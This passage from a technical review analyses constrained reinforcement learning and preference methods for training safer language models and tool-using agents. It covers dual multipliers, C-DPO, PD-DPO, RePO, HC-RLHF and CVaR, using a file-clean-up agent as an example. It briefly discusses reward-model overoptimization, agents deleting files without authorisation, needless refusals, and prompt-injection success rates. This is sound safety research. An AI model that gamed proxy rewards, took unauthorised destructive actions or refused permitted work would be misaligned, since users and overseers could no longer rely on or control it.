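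### Solving for the multiplier before training

With a KL penalty, the best policy for each $\lambda$ has a closed form when the model writes a single response. Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves a function of one variable, which Chittepu and colleagues write as

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda d$$

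A trainer can estimate the dual function from reference-model responses, find the $\lambda$ that minimises it, and then train the policy once with that $\lambda$ fixed, so the multiplier can't oscillate during training. Huang, Li and colleagues introduced this approach in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024).

However, nothing corrects the multiplier if it is wrong. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* objects that a neural network may not reach the closed-form policy, and its cost can then differ from the calculated one. The estimate can also miss good responses that the reference model rarely gives. If a safe and helpful response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 16 samples will miss it for 98% of prompts. The calculation would then overestimate how much helpfulness must be given up for safety. Repeating the process after each training run would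 correct such errors, but each repetition requires another full run.

### Methods that learn from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without generating new ones or fitting a separate reward model. Its loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

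This raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, measured against the reference model. The derivation uses the closed-form policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities.

A budget complicates this because annotators compare responses on helpfulness or on harm, and nobody labels which response is better at a particular $\lambda$. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) solves this with separate reward and cost models. Its method, C-DPO, uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose the preferred response in each existing pair, trains a model on those preferences with DPO, then measures the model's cost and adjusts $\lambda$ before the next round. The table shows average scores on 2,000 test prompts, with a cost limit of 0.

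| Model | Reward | Cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues consider $\lambda = 0.4$ the best choice because it gives the highest reward among the models within the cost limit. But if the cost scores are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of this model's responses have a positive cost and so count as unsafe, compared with about 13% for Beaver-v1. C-DPO uses almost the entire budget, as a constrained method should, but a budget on the average cost is a poor safety limit. The models also started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

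SACPO, a method that Wachi and colleagues published in 2024, trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards. The closed form explains why this can work. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward alone, then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_r\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

so the helpful model can serve as the reference for safety training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* objects that SACPO needs to know the right multiplier in advance and has no way to learn it.

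The method in that paper, PD-DPO, also begins with a model trained by DPO on helpfulness. It then uses the safety comparisons in a rearranged loss. The original reference model cancels out of this loss, leaving

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_u$ the less safe one. This is ordinary DPO with the helpful model as its reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as its strength, exactly what the relation behind SACPO implies. For a fixed $\lambda$, the two methods therefore seem to differ mainly in implementation. PD-DPO's real addition is a dual update that uses new safety labels on responses from the current model. Its theoretical guarantee covers a policy picked at random from all the training rounds, so it isn't a last-iterate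 guarantee.

PD-DPO trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three and fits on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. The researchers mostly ran it with fixed multipliers from 1 to 4. They also continued training the $\lambda = 2$ model with an adaptive multiplier, which improved its scores considerably in less than an hour. Beaver-v3 still did better on the Safe RLHF test prompts. The adaptive version used one cost model from the Safe RLHF project and the evaluation used another, so its gains may partly reflect similarities between the two cost models.

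### Applying the multiplier at decoding

LARA, the method from Chittepu and colleagues, uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose among sampled responses (best-of-$N$ sampling) and lets an operator change the budget without retraining. They report that it improved the balance between helpfulness and harm and performed nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model.

The multiplier has been described as exact for methods that score whole responses, but picking the highest score isn't the same as sampling from the closed-form policy. Suppose half of a model's responses are risky, with reward 0.9 and cost 0.1, and the rest are safe, with reward 0.7 and cost 0. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a budget of 0.02, the closed-form policy meets the budget at $\lambda = 2.69$. Safe responses then score higher, so best-of-8 picks a risky one only if all eight samples are risky, and the average cost is 0.0004, far below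 the budget. With $\lambda$ just under 2, best-of-8 almost always picks a risky response and the average cost jumps to nearly 0.1. Best-of-$N$ therefore brings back the abrupt change that the KL penalty had smoothed out. A trainer could avoid this surprise by measuring the cost of the responses that best-of-$N$ selects.

### Trust regions and barriers

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, enforces the budget in each policy update. It looks for the best new policy within a small KL distance $\delta$ of the current policy $\pi_k$, subject to a predicted cost:

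$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^C(s,a)\big] \le d$$

Here $A^C$ is the cost advantage, and the expectation is over states from the current policy and actions from the new one. Each update solves for its own multiplier, so errors from earlier updates don't accumulate and cause overshoot.

However, Stooke and colleagues note that CPO needs a slow search for an acceptable step, and that simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier Safety Gym comparison. CPO's lack of memory would also be a disadvantage when violations are rare. If a batch happens to contain no violations, CPO has little basis for restricting the update, whereas an accumulated multiplier would hardly change.

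Barrier methods raise the penalty as cost approaches the budget. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call their version PCPO. With $g = J_C - d$, which is negative under budget, it subtracts

$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -1/\tau^2 \\[2mm] \tau g - \dfrac{1}{\tau}\log\dfrac{1}{\tau^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

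A plain logarithm is undefined when the policy is over budget, so older barrier methods need a starting policy that is within budget. The straight-line part of $\varphi_\tau$ removes this requirement. The slope of $\varphi_\tau$ acts as the multiplier, equal to $1/(-\tau g)$ in the logarithmic part and $\tau$ in the straight part.

With $\tau = 100$ and no KL penalty, the two-strategy agent would settle where the slope is 2, with a violation rate of 1.5% and a success rate of 73%. That success rate is one percentage point below the best possible, a gap equal to the theoretical limit of $1/\tau$ for a single constraint. A larger $\tau$ would shrink this gap but make the penalty more sensitive to noise. Even at $\tau = 100$, the multiplier from a batch of 64 trajectories would be 0.5 with no violations, 2.3 with one, and 100 with two or more. At a true violation rate of 1.5%, about a quarter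 of batches would contain at least two violations.

PCPO also adds an intrinsic reward for exploring near the cost limit. This reward uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so it rewards actions that raise cost as much as actions that lower it. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and more stable training, but encouraging exploration near the limit seems risky for an agent that can delete files.

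### What an agent's tool replies change

Smoothing, caps, PID control and the optimistic correction to $\ln\lambda$ need only a cost estimate from each batch, so a trainer can add them without changing the rest of an agent's training. CPO and PCPO were also designed for tasks with many steps, although computing CPO's updates for a large language model would be difficult.

One-shot dualization, C-DPO, SACPO, PD-DPO and LARA don't carry over directly to tool-using agents, because their closed form assumes that the policy chooses everything in the response. Tool replies have the same probabilities under the trained and reference models, so they cancel from DPO's probability ratios, but their randomness still affects the reward and cost. For example, if one agent sends an email to an address that happens to be out of date and another sends the same email to a current one, comparing the two trajectories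 would attribute the difference in outcome to the policies, even though neither chose it. This problem disappears when tool replies are fully predictable from the history.

Stored pairs are also harder to use for agents than for single-turn chat. In single-turn chat, a trainer can score any stored response and compute how likely the current model is to give it, without generating new responses. But an agent that takes a new action needs the tool's reply, which the stored data don't contain. A trainer could still use C-DPO and PD-DPO on recorded trajectories, but measuring the new policy's cost would require running it with real or simulated tools.

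Best-of-$N$ selection has a more basic problem, because an agent can't execute eight complete trajectories on a real file system and keep the safest. It could instead propose eight options for the next command, score them, and execute one. The cost model would then have to predict each command's possible consequences later in the task from a history that may not show who owns the files.

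## Constraints on several reward and cost models at once

An agent may need limits on unauthorised actions, leaked data and needless refusals at the same time. An early study of several constraints on a language model dealt with writing quality rather than safety. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used two rewards to train GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The METEOR score measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote, and the intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question.

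### Rewards that are useful only up to a point

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) showed that optimising one imperfect reward model too far can lower true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues believe they were the first to study this problem in combinations of reward models. They call the reward score at which quality peaks the proxy point. To find it, they trained on two rewards, one at a time and without a KL penalty, and plotted a separate evaluation score against each reward. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased.

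These separate peaks can be wrong when both rewards are used, because the rewards are correlated. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so the METEOR peak shows where to stop only for the combinations of scores that METEOR training produces. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. Its maximum, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, differs from the separate peaks.

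They used these values as thresholds in several methods:

| Method | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of rewards | Limit on KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at most its threshold; limit on KL |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Each reward at least its threshold |
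| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Each reward equal to its threshold |

In ξ-PPO the multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down after it passes its threshold.

Averaged over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison with PPO was fair in the amount of tuning, because choosing PPO's fixed weights and finding the thresholds took ten runs each. All-PPO did worse, and its multipliers oscillated, probably because its objective raises the same rewards that its constraints hold down. Raising or lowering ξ-PPO's thresholds by 10% gave worse results, as did setting them at the separately measured peaks.

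The evaluation score, however, averages six automatic measures of word overlap and diversity and includes no human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures so that both rewards would show a peak. One model answered a patient with a sore throat by asking "What's wrong with your food?", and this reply scored 0.67, near the top of the published samples. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold two rewards near chosen values, and that this helps if the values are right, but not where human-judged quality would peak.

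A version that takes less compute searches for the thresholds during a single run, using occasional evaluations. It also beat PPO with three rewards, while using a third of the total training steps. However, the third reward was BLEU, one of the six measures in the evaluation score.

In later work, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that a threshold on the score keeps the policy too close to the initial model. They penalise unfamiliar responses instead of high scores. In their tests, a reward model ranked pairs of responses correctly 75.9% of the time when they resembled its training data and 58.1% when they didn't. A safety budget would have the same weakness, because a low average cost is little evidence of safety if the agent has moved to behaviour unlike the cost model's training data.

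### K costs and K multipliers

With $K$ costs, each has its own budget $d_k$ and multiplier $\lambda_k$:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Each dual update uses only its own cost:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta(\hat J_{C_k} - d_k),\; 0\big)$$

The multipliers still affect each other because they all act on the same policy. Under joint normalisation, they also interact through the shared standard deviation. A minimum on a second reward fits the same form if the trainer treats the negated reward as a cost. As with a single cost, the optimal $\lambda_k$ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as budget $k$ is loosened.

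Slater's condition is harder to meet with several cost constraints. As stated in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, it requires a single policy that satisfies every constraint by a positive margin, so having a different policy for each constraint isn't enough.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

Suppose that in 30% of requests the clean-up agent can't find out who owns the files. In a third of these, or 10% of all requests, the user has no right to delete the files. An agent that always acts takes an unauthorised action in 10% of runs. One that always declines the unclear requests refuses needlessly in 20% of runs. The budgets are 2% for unauthorised actions and 5% for needless refusals.

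If the agent acts on unclear requests with probability $p$, the two rates are

$$u = 0.10p, \qquad r = 0.20(1-p)$$

Meeting the first budget requires $p \le 0.2$ and meeting the second requires $p \ge 0.75$, so no policy of this kind meets both.

To see what training does, suppose the task reward ignores ownership, so acting on unclear requests adds 0.3 to the average reward. The agent then prefers acting when

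$$0.3 - 0.1\lambda_u + 0.2\lambda_r > 0$$

With both multipliers starting at zero and a step size of 0.5, $\lambda_u$ rises by 0.04 per update and reaches 3 after 75 updates. Declining then becomes attractive, refusals go over budget, and $\lambda_r$ starts to rise too. From this point the two penalties offset each other. Ignoring the swings that a delayed policy causes, the agent acts 64% of the time on average, which gives 6.4% unauthorised actions and 7.2% needless refusals. Each update adds about 0.022 to $\lambda_u$ and 0.011 to $\lambda_r$, so both multipliers keep growing indefinitely while the agent's average behaviour stays the same.

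If the multipliers have caps, the caps determine which budget the agent meets:

| Cap on $\lambda_u$ | Cap on $\lambda_r$ | Final $\lambda_u$ | Final $\lambda_r$ | Unauthorised actions | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 2% | 16% |

With equal caps, the agent here meets its refusal budget exactly but exceeds its limit on unauthorised actions almost fourfold, because $\lambda_u$ reaches its cap first. The same would happen whenever the cap on $\lambda_u$ is below 3 plus twice the cap on $\lambda_r$.

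A biased scorer can also make a multiplier rise, so a trainer who sees both multipliers rising should check the scorers as well as the budgets.

### Testing feasibility before training

A trainer can prove that a set of budgets is feasible by finding one policy, or a random mix of policies, that meets all of them. The trainer can easily produce candidates by giving the untrained model different instructions, such as to act at once, to decline when unsure, or to ask the owner. The trainer then runs each version on the same prompts and records its rates of unauthorised actions and needless refusals. If asking the owner gives 1% unauthorised actions and 3% needless refusals, the budgets in the example are feasible.

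Failure to find a policy that meets every budget doesn't prove that none exists. Proving that requires a weighted sum of the costs that exceeds the same weighted sum of the budgets whatever the agent does. In the example, $2u + r$ equals 0.20 for every $p$, while the budgets allow at most $2(0.02) + 0.05 = 0.09$. For a real agent, the trainer can sample several trajectories per prompt, take the lowest weighted cost, and average these minimums over prompts. This estimate is optimistic because taking the minimum also selects for lucky tool replies. If it still exceeds the weighted budget, probably no policy close to the current model can meet all the budgets. The trainer should repeat the test with several sets of weights, since only some will reveal the conflict.

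Moskovitz and colleagues found that their automatic search sometimes proposed infeasible targets, pairing a very high METEOR threshold with a very low intent threshold, and the agent would spend most of its run trying to reach them. They started the search near the untrained model's own scores and limited each attempt to an eighth of the training steps.

### One violation counted twice

Suppose a trainer has one cost for deleting a file without permission and another for losing data that has no backup. Deleting a colleague's only copy of a dataset triggers both, and if the penalties are fixed, their sum can fall outside the usable range. For the eight clean-up attempts, that range is 0.67 to 2. A single penalty of 1.5 works, but two add up to 3, which is enough to reinforce declining the task.

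Learned multipliers partly correct for this. If two costs always occur together and have the same budget, only the sum of their multipliers affects the policy, and that sum settles at the same value a single multiplier would. But it reaches that value twice as fast, because both multipliers respond to the same excess. In the two-strategy agent with a delay of 20 updates, the multiplier overshot its value of 2 by 0.8. With a duplicated cost, the sum would overshoot by 1.6.

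Duplicated costs also make the multipliers impossible to interpret separately. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty, the curvature of the dual function is proportional to the covariance of the constrained scores. If one score duplicates another, the dual function is flat in one direction, and many pairs of multipliers produce the same policy. A cost's multiplier may then be near zero only because its duplicate's multiplier already enforces the constraint.

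The share of runs with any violation also depends on how often violations overlap. Five budgets of 1% each allow violations in up to 5% of runs if no two occur in the same run, but in only 1% if they always occur together. A designer who wants to limit this share needs a separate budget for it.

### Which quantity to maximise

A trainer can maximise task success under a violation budget, or minimise violations subject to a minimum success rate. For the two-strategy agent, a 2% violation budget and a 74% success floor both lead to the 20% mix. If the careful strategy then improves from 70% success to 80%, the two constraints give different results. Under the violation budget, the agent keeps the 20% mix and succeeds 82% of the time, with violations still at 2%. Under the success floor, it always uses the careful strategy, with 80% success and no violations.

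*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* tests the second arrangement on PKU-SafeRLHF data with two candidate responses per prompt. Maximising safety subject to a helpfulness floor of −0.647 raised the learned safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 and the helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65. Both are reward-model scores, so the increases show that the optimisation worked but don't show whether people would find the responses safer.

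A constant bias in a score shifts a constraint but doesn't change which policy maximises an objective. A score that ranks trajectories well but has an unreliable average is therefore better used as the objective than as a constraint.

When two budgets conflict, the designer can also rank them. One way is to fix the more important budget, find the lowest level of the other cost achievable within it, and set the second budget slightly above that level. In the clean-up example, a 2% limit on unauthorised actions makes 16% the lowest possible rate of needless refusals. Unequal caps lead to the same policy, but the designer then learns the 16% figure only after training. GDPO similarly ranks rewards by giving an easy reward only after a harder one passes a threshold.

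### Paired risk constraints in CARGO-VL

*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts opposing constraints on a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers questions from an image and a text. Each question comes in four versions: both sources are right, only the image is right, only the text is right, or neither is right. In the last case, the model should abstain. The reward scores each answer and whether the model changes its behaviour correctly between versions.

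The three constraints let the model answer in at most 35% of cases where neither source is right, let it abstain on at most 10% of answerable questions, and keep its accuracy within five percentage points of the model before reinforcement learning. Training updates the three multipliers every fourth policy update, using a separate batch of 16 examples, and caps each at 10. An ablation replaces the multipliers with fixed penalties of 1.5 for an unsafe answer and 0.5 for a needless abstention, averaged over the four versions.

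| Training | Correct when only the image is right | Correct when neither is right | Abstentions on Modality-Bias, a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on individual answers | 43.1% | 96.8% | not given |
| Fixed penalties | 44.9% | 94.0% | 42.0% |
| CARGO-VL | 48.1% | 98.2% | 1.1% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adaptive multipliers prevent excessive abstention. The difference on Modality-Bias is large and averaged over three seeds, but the multipliers may have had very little effect. With 256 policy updates, there were only 64 dual updates, each with a step size of 0.05. If the multiplier for unsafe answers started at zero, it could have reached at most 2.1, even if the model had answered every unanswerable question. Exceeding the budget by ten percentage points at every update would have raised it to only 0.32. Jiang and colleagues report neither the multipliers' values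 nor whether the model met its budgets.

The fixed penalties also favoured abstaining. Without them, one unsafe answer in an otherwise perfect set of four lowers the reward by 0.70, and one needless abstention lowers it by 1.40. With them, the reductions are about 1.08 and 1.53. The ablation therefore compares two different trade-offs, and a better-chosen pair of constants might have closed much of the gap.

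With joint normalisation and only two rollouts in each training group, the higher-scoring rollout gets $+1$ and the other gets $-1$, however small the difference. A multiplier can therefore affect the update only by changing which rollout scores higher.

### Four weighted dimensions in RUBAS

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents on four dimensions of behaviour, without budgets or multipliers. The dimensions are helpfulness and the safety of tool choices, tool arguments and the final response. For each task, GPT-5.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Programs check all the criteria except refusals, which a model judges. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1, and the rubric score is the average of the four, weighted by the type of request. Empty reasoning and unfinished trajectories incur separate penalties.

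The last two columns show the rubric score of an agent that fails one dimension completely and gets full marks on the others.

| Request | Tool weight | Argument weight | Response weight | Helpfulness weight | Fails tool safety | Fails helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.78 | −0.33 |

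For sensitive requests, which are legitimate but risky, an unsafe tool call and an unhelpful answer receive the same penalty. Violating a strict criterion results in a penalty score for its dimension, but good scores on the other dimensions can offset it.

Loye and colleagues trained on 2,353 synthetic tasks with GRPO and limited each conversation to four turns. Their rule-based baseline follows the veto-like reward of Sha and colleagues. In the table, average risk combines results from four agent-safety benchmarks, and tool accuracy comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard.

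| Model | Risk, original | Risk, rule-based | Risk, RUBAS | Tool accuracy, original | Tool accuracy, RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | Training collapsed | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

RUBAS did clearly better than the rule-based reward on the smallest Qwen model but only slightly better on the larger one, where 78% of direct prompt-injection attacks still succeeded. In one test case similar to the clean-up task, a user asked the agent to clear unnecessary files. Most of the baselines deleted files, while the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation.

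The exact weights seem to matter less than one would expect given how many there are. Letting GPT-5.1 choose weights for each task changed safety by at most 3.0 percentage points and tool accuracy by at most 1.0. Removing a whole dimension had larger effects on Qwen3-8B. Safety fell by 12.0 points without the response dimension and by 5.7 without the tool dimension. Without the argument dimension, safety rose by 6.2 points and tool accuracy fell by 3.8. Loye and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between safety and utility. But the weights are normalised, so removing one dimension also increases the others' shares. On sensitive requests, removing the argument dimension raises the tool dimension's share from 29% to 38%.

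This is more direct evidence about tool-using agents than the experiments with GPT-2 or CARGO-VL, but a designer can't tell from a weight of 2.5 how often the trained agent will call a forbidden tool. Since RUBAS's checks return 0 or 1, a trainer could set a limit on that rate and learn the weight as a Lagrange multiplier.

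## Limits stricter than an average

A limit on how often an agent calls a forbidden tool is still a limit on an average. An agent with a 1% violation rate commits violations in 1,000 of every 100,000 tasks, and the budget places no restriction on which tasks those are. Suppose nine in ten requests are harmless lookups and the rest are clean-ups of shared folders:

| Task type | Share of tasks | Violation rate | Violations per 100,000 tasks |
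|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Shared-folder clean-ups | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| All tasks | 100% | 1% | 1,000 |

The agent meets a 1% budget exactly, but it has a 10% chance of making an unauthorised deletion whenever someone asks it to clean a shared folder.

Training tends to concentrate violations in certain tasks. A single Lagrange multiplier penalizes violations equally across all tasks, so the best policy uses its allowed violations where breaking a rule raises success the most. This is efficient if all violations are equally bad, but hard to defend if a few people bear all the harm.

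The simplest remedy is a separate 1% violation limit for clean-ups, but the agent could still concentrate its violations in one department's folders. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave less data to set each multiplier.

### A limit on every response

When costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, very safe responses can also offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

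Their method, RePO, starts from the requirement that $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and response. This is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)] = 0$, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. RePO therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max(C, 0)]$$

No policy can make the last expectation negative, so Slater's condition fails and the usual duality argument doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues instead treat $\lambda$ as a penalty that never falls:

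$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \alpha \cdot \text{batch average of } \max(C,0),\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

At each step, the trainer splits the batch by the sign of the cost. Safe responses contribute only their reward advantage, and unsafe ones contribute $(A^R - \lambda A^C)/(1+\lambda)$. With a KL penalty, no finite $\lambda$ removes every unsafe response, so in a long enough run the cap on $\lambda$ determines the final trade-off between reward and cost.

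The published algorithm doesn't quite follow its objective. Suppose a prompt's responses have costs of −3, 2 and 10 equally often, so the cost critic predicts 3. The response with a cost of 2 then has a cost advantage of about −1, so the penalty reinforces it although it is unsafe, and gives the safe response no credit for being safe.

Even so, RePO did well on Llama3.2-3B. The table gives the cost model's judgments on the Safe RLHF test prompts and GPT-4o's on a separate set of safety prompts.

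| Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 points below its limit of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe, which is good evidence of safety compensation. The evidence that clipping the cost fixes this is weaker. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison between Safe RLHF and RePO as an ablation of the clipped cost, but for RePO they also scaled the reward objective by 0.05, left the cost objective at full size, and used a learning rate 2.5 times higher. They list no such scaling in their settings for Safe RLHF.

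RePO adds little for an agent whose cost is 0 or 1, because $\max(C,0)$ then equals $C$ and the method becomes an ordinary penalty with a budget of zero. For the agent with a risky and a careful strategy, a zero budget lowers the best success rate from 74% to 70%.

### A limit that must pass a held-out test

An average measured during training can fall within the cost limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) proposes HC-RLHF, which limits the probability of releasing a model because of such luck. The designer chooses the cost limit $\tau$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, and the trainer sets aside some prompts for a final test.

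Training on the remaining prompts uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $K$ grows when the batch or the test set is small. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the trainer computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

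where $m$ is the number of responses, $s$ their standard deviation and $t$ a quantile of Student's distribution. If $U \le \tau$, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator might keep the old model. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 10, the average must be about 0.2 below the limit in a test of 4,000 responses, and about 1.3 below it in a test of 100.

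In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee, although the trials resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. In a single run at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

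The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, so many safe responses can offset a few very harmful ones. The limit is also hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues left out the sign terms that make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses in Safe RLHF's cost model. A certified average below zero therefore doesn't mean that the typical response is safe.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

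An agent's designer can apply the same idea directly to violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, then $n$ independent trajectories are all free of violations with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, a designer needs enough clean trajectories to make this probability at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

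This gives 299 trajectories for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. The trajectories must come from separate tasks, since eight attempts at one prompt tend to fail together.

Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% gets through 299 trajectories without a violation only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. Allowing one violation makes the test easier to pass but raises the number of trajectories needed for the 1% claim to 473.

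The claim also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. With the mix above, 299 trajectories include about 30 clean-ups, and 30 clean-ups without a violation show only that the violation rate on clean-ups is below about 10%. Claiming a rate below 1% for clean-ups requires 299 of them without a violation.

Missed violations further increase the number of trajectories required. If a judge catches 31% of violations, as GLM-5.2 did on MCPHunt, supporting the 1% claim takes 965 trajectories without a true alarm. A person would also have to check the alarms, because at a 2.1% false-alarm rate almost every test of this size contains some false ones.

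The claim no longer holds when the tasks change. Suppose an agent violates a constraint in 10% of clean-ups and in no other requests. If clean-ups grow from 10% to 30% of requests, its overall violation rate rises from 1% to 3%, even though its weights haven't changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a stable distribution of prompts, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A new email client or a new kind of injected instruction can also invalidate the test.

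A change in the policy has the same effect. The clean trajectories are evidence about one set of weights with one system prompt and one sampling method, and further training produces a different agent. Testing many checkpoints and keeping whichever passes also weakens the claim. If ten checkpoints each have a true rate of 1% and are tested independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

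### Limits on the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst part of a distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), on general reinforcement learning, writes the constraint as

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon[Z^C] = \mathbb{E}\big[Z^C \mid Z^C \ge F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)\big] \le \beta$$

where $Z^C$ is the total discounted cost, $F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$ is the level that only the worst share $\epsilon$ of runs reach, and $\beta$ is the limit. If several runs tie at that level, the average includes only enough of them to make up the share $\epsilon$.

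The three file-deleting agents from the discussion of cost measures illustrate what limits stricter than an average add. Agent A deleted a log file in 20 of 1,000 runs, agent B deleted old backups in 2, and agent C deleted an irreplaceable dataset in 5.

| Agent | Average severity, all runs | Average severity, worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.025 | 2.5 |

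A and C have similar average costs, but only A meets a limit of 1.5 on the worst 1%. Such a limit is useful only if the costs record severity. For a 0-or-1 cost with violation rate $p$, CVaR is $p/\epsilon$ up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it to 0.2 for the worst 5% is the same as limiting $p$ to 1%.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the reward instead of imposing a separate cost limit. They maximise the average return of the worst share $\alpha$ of trajectories. Leaving out importance weights, the gradient for a batch of $B$ is

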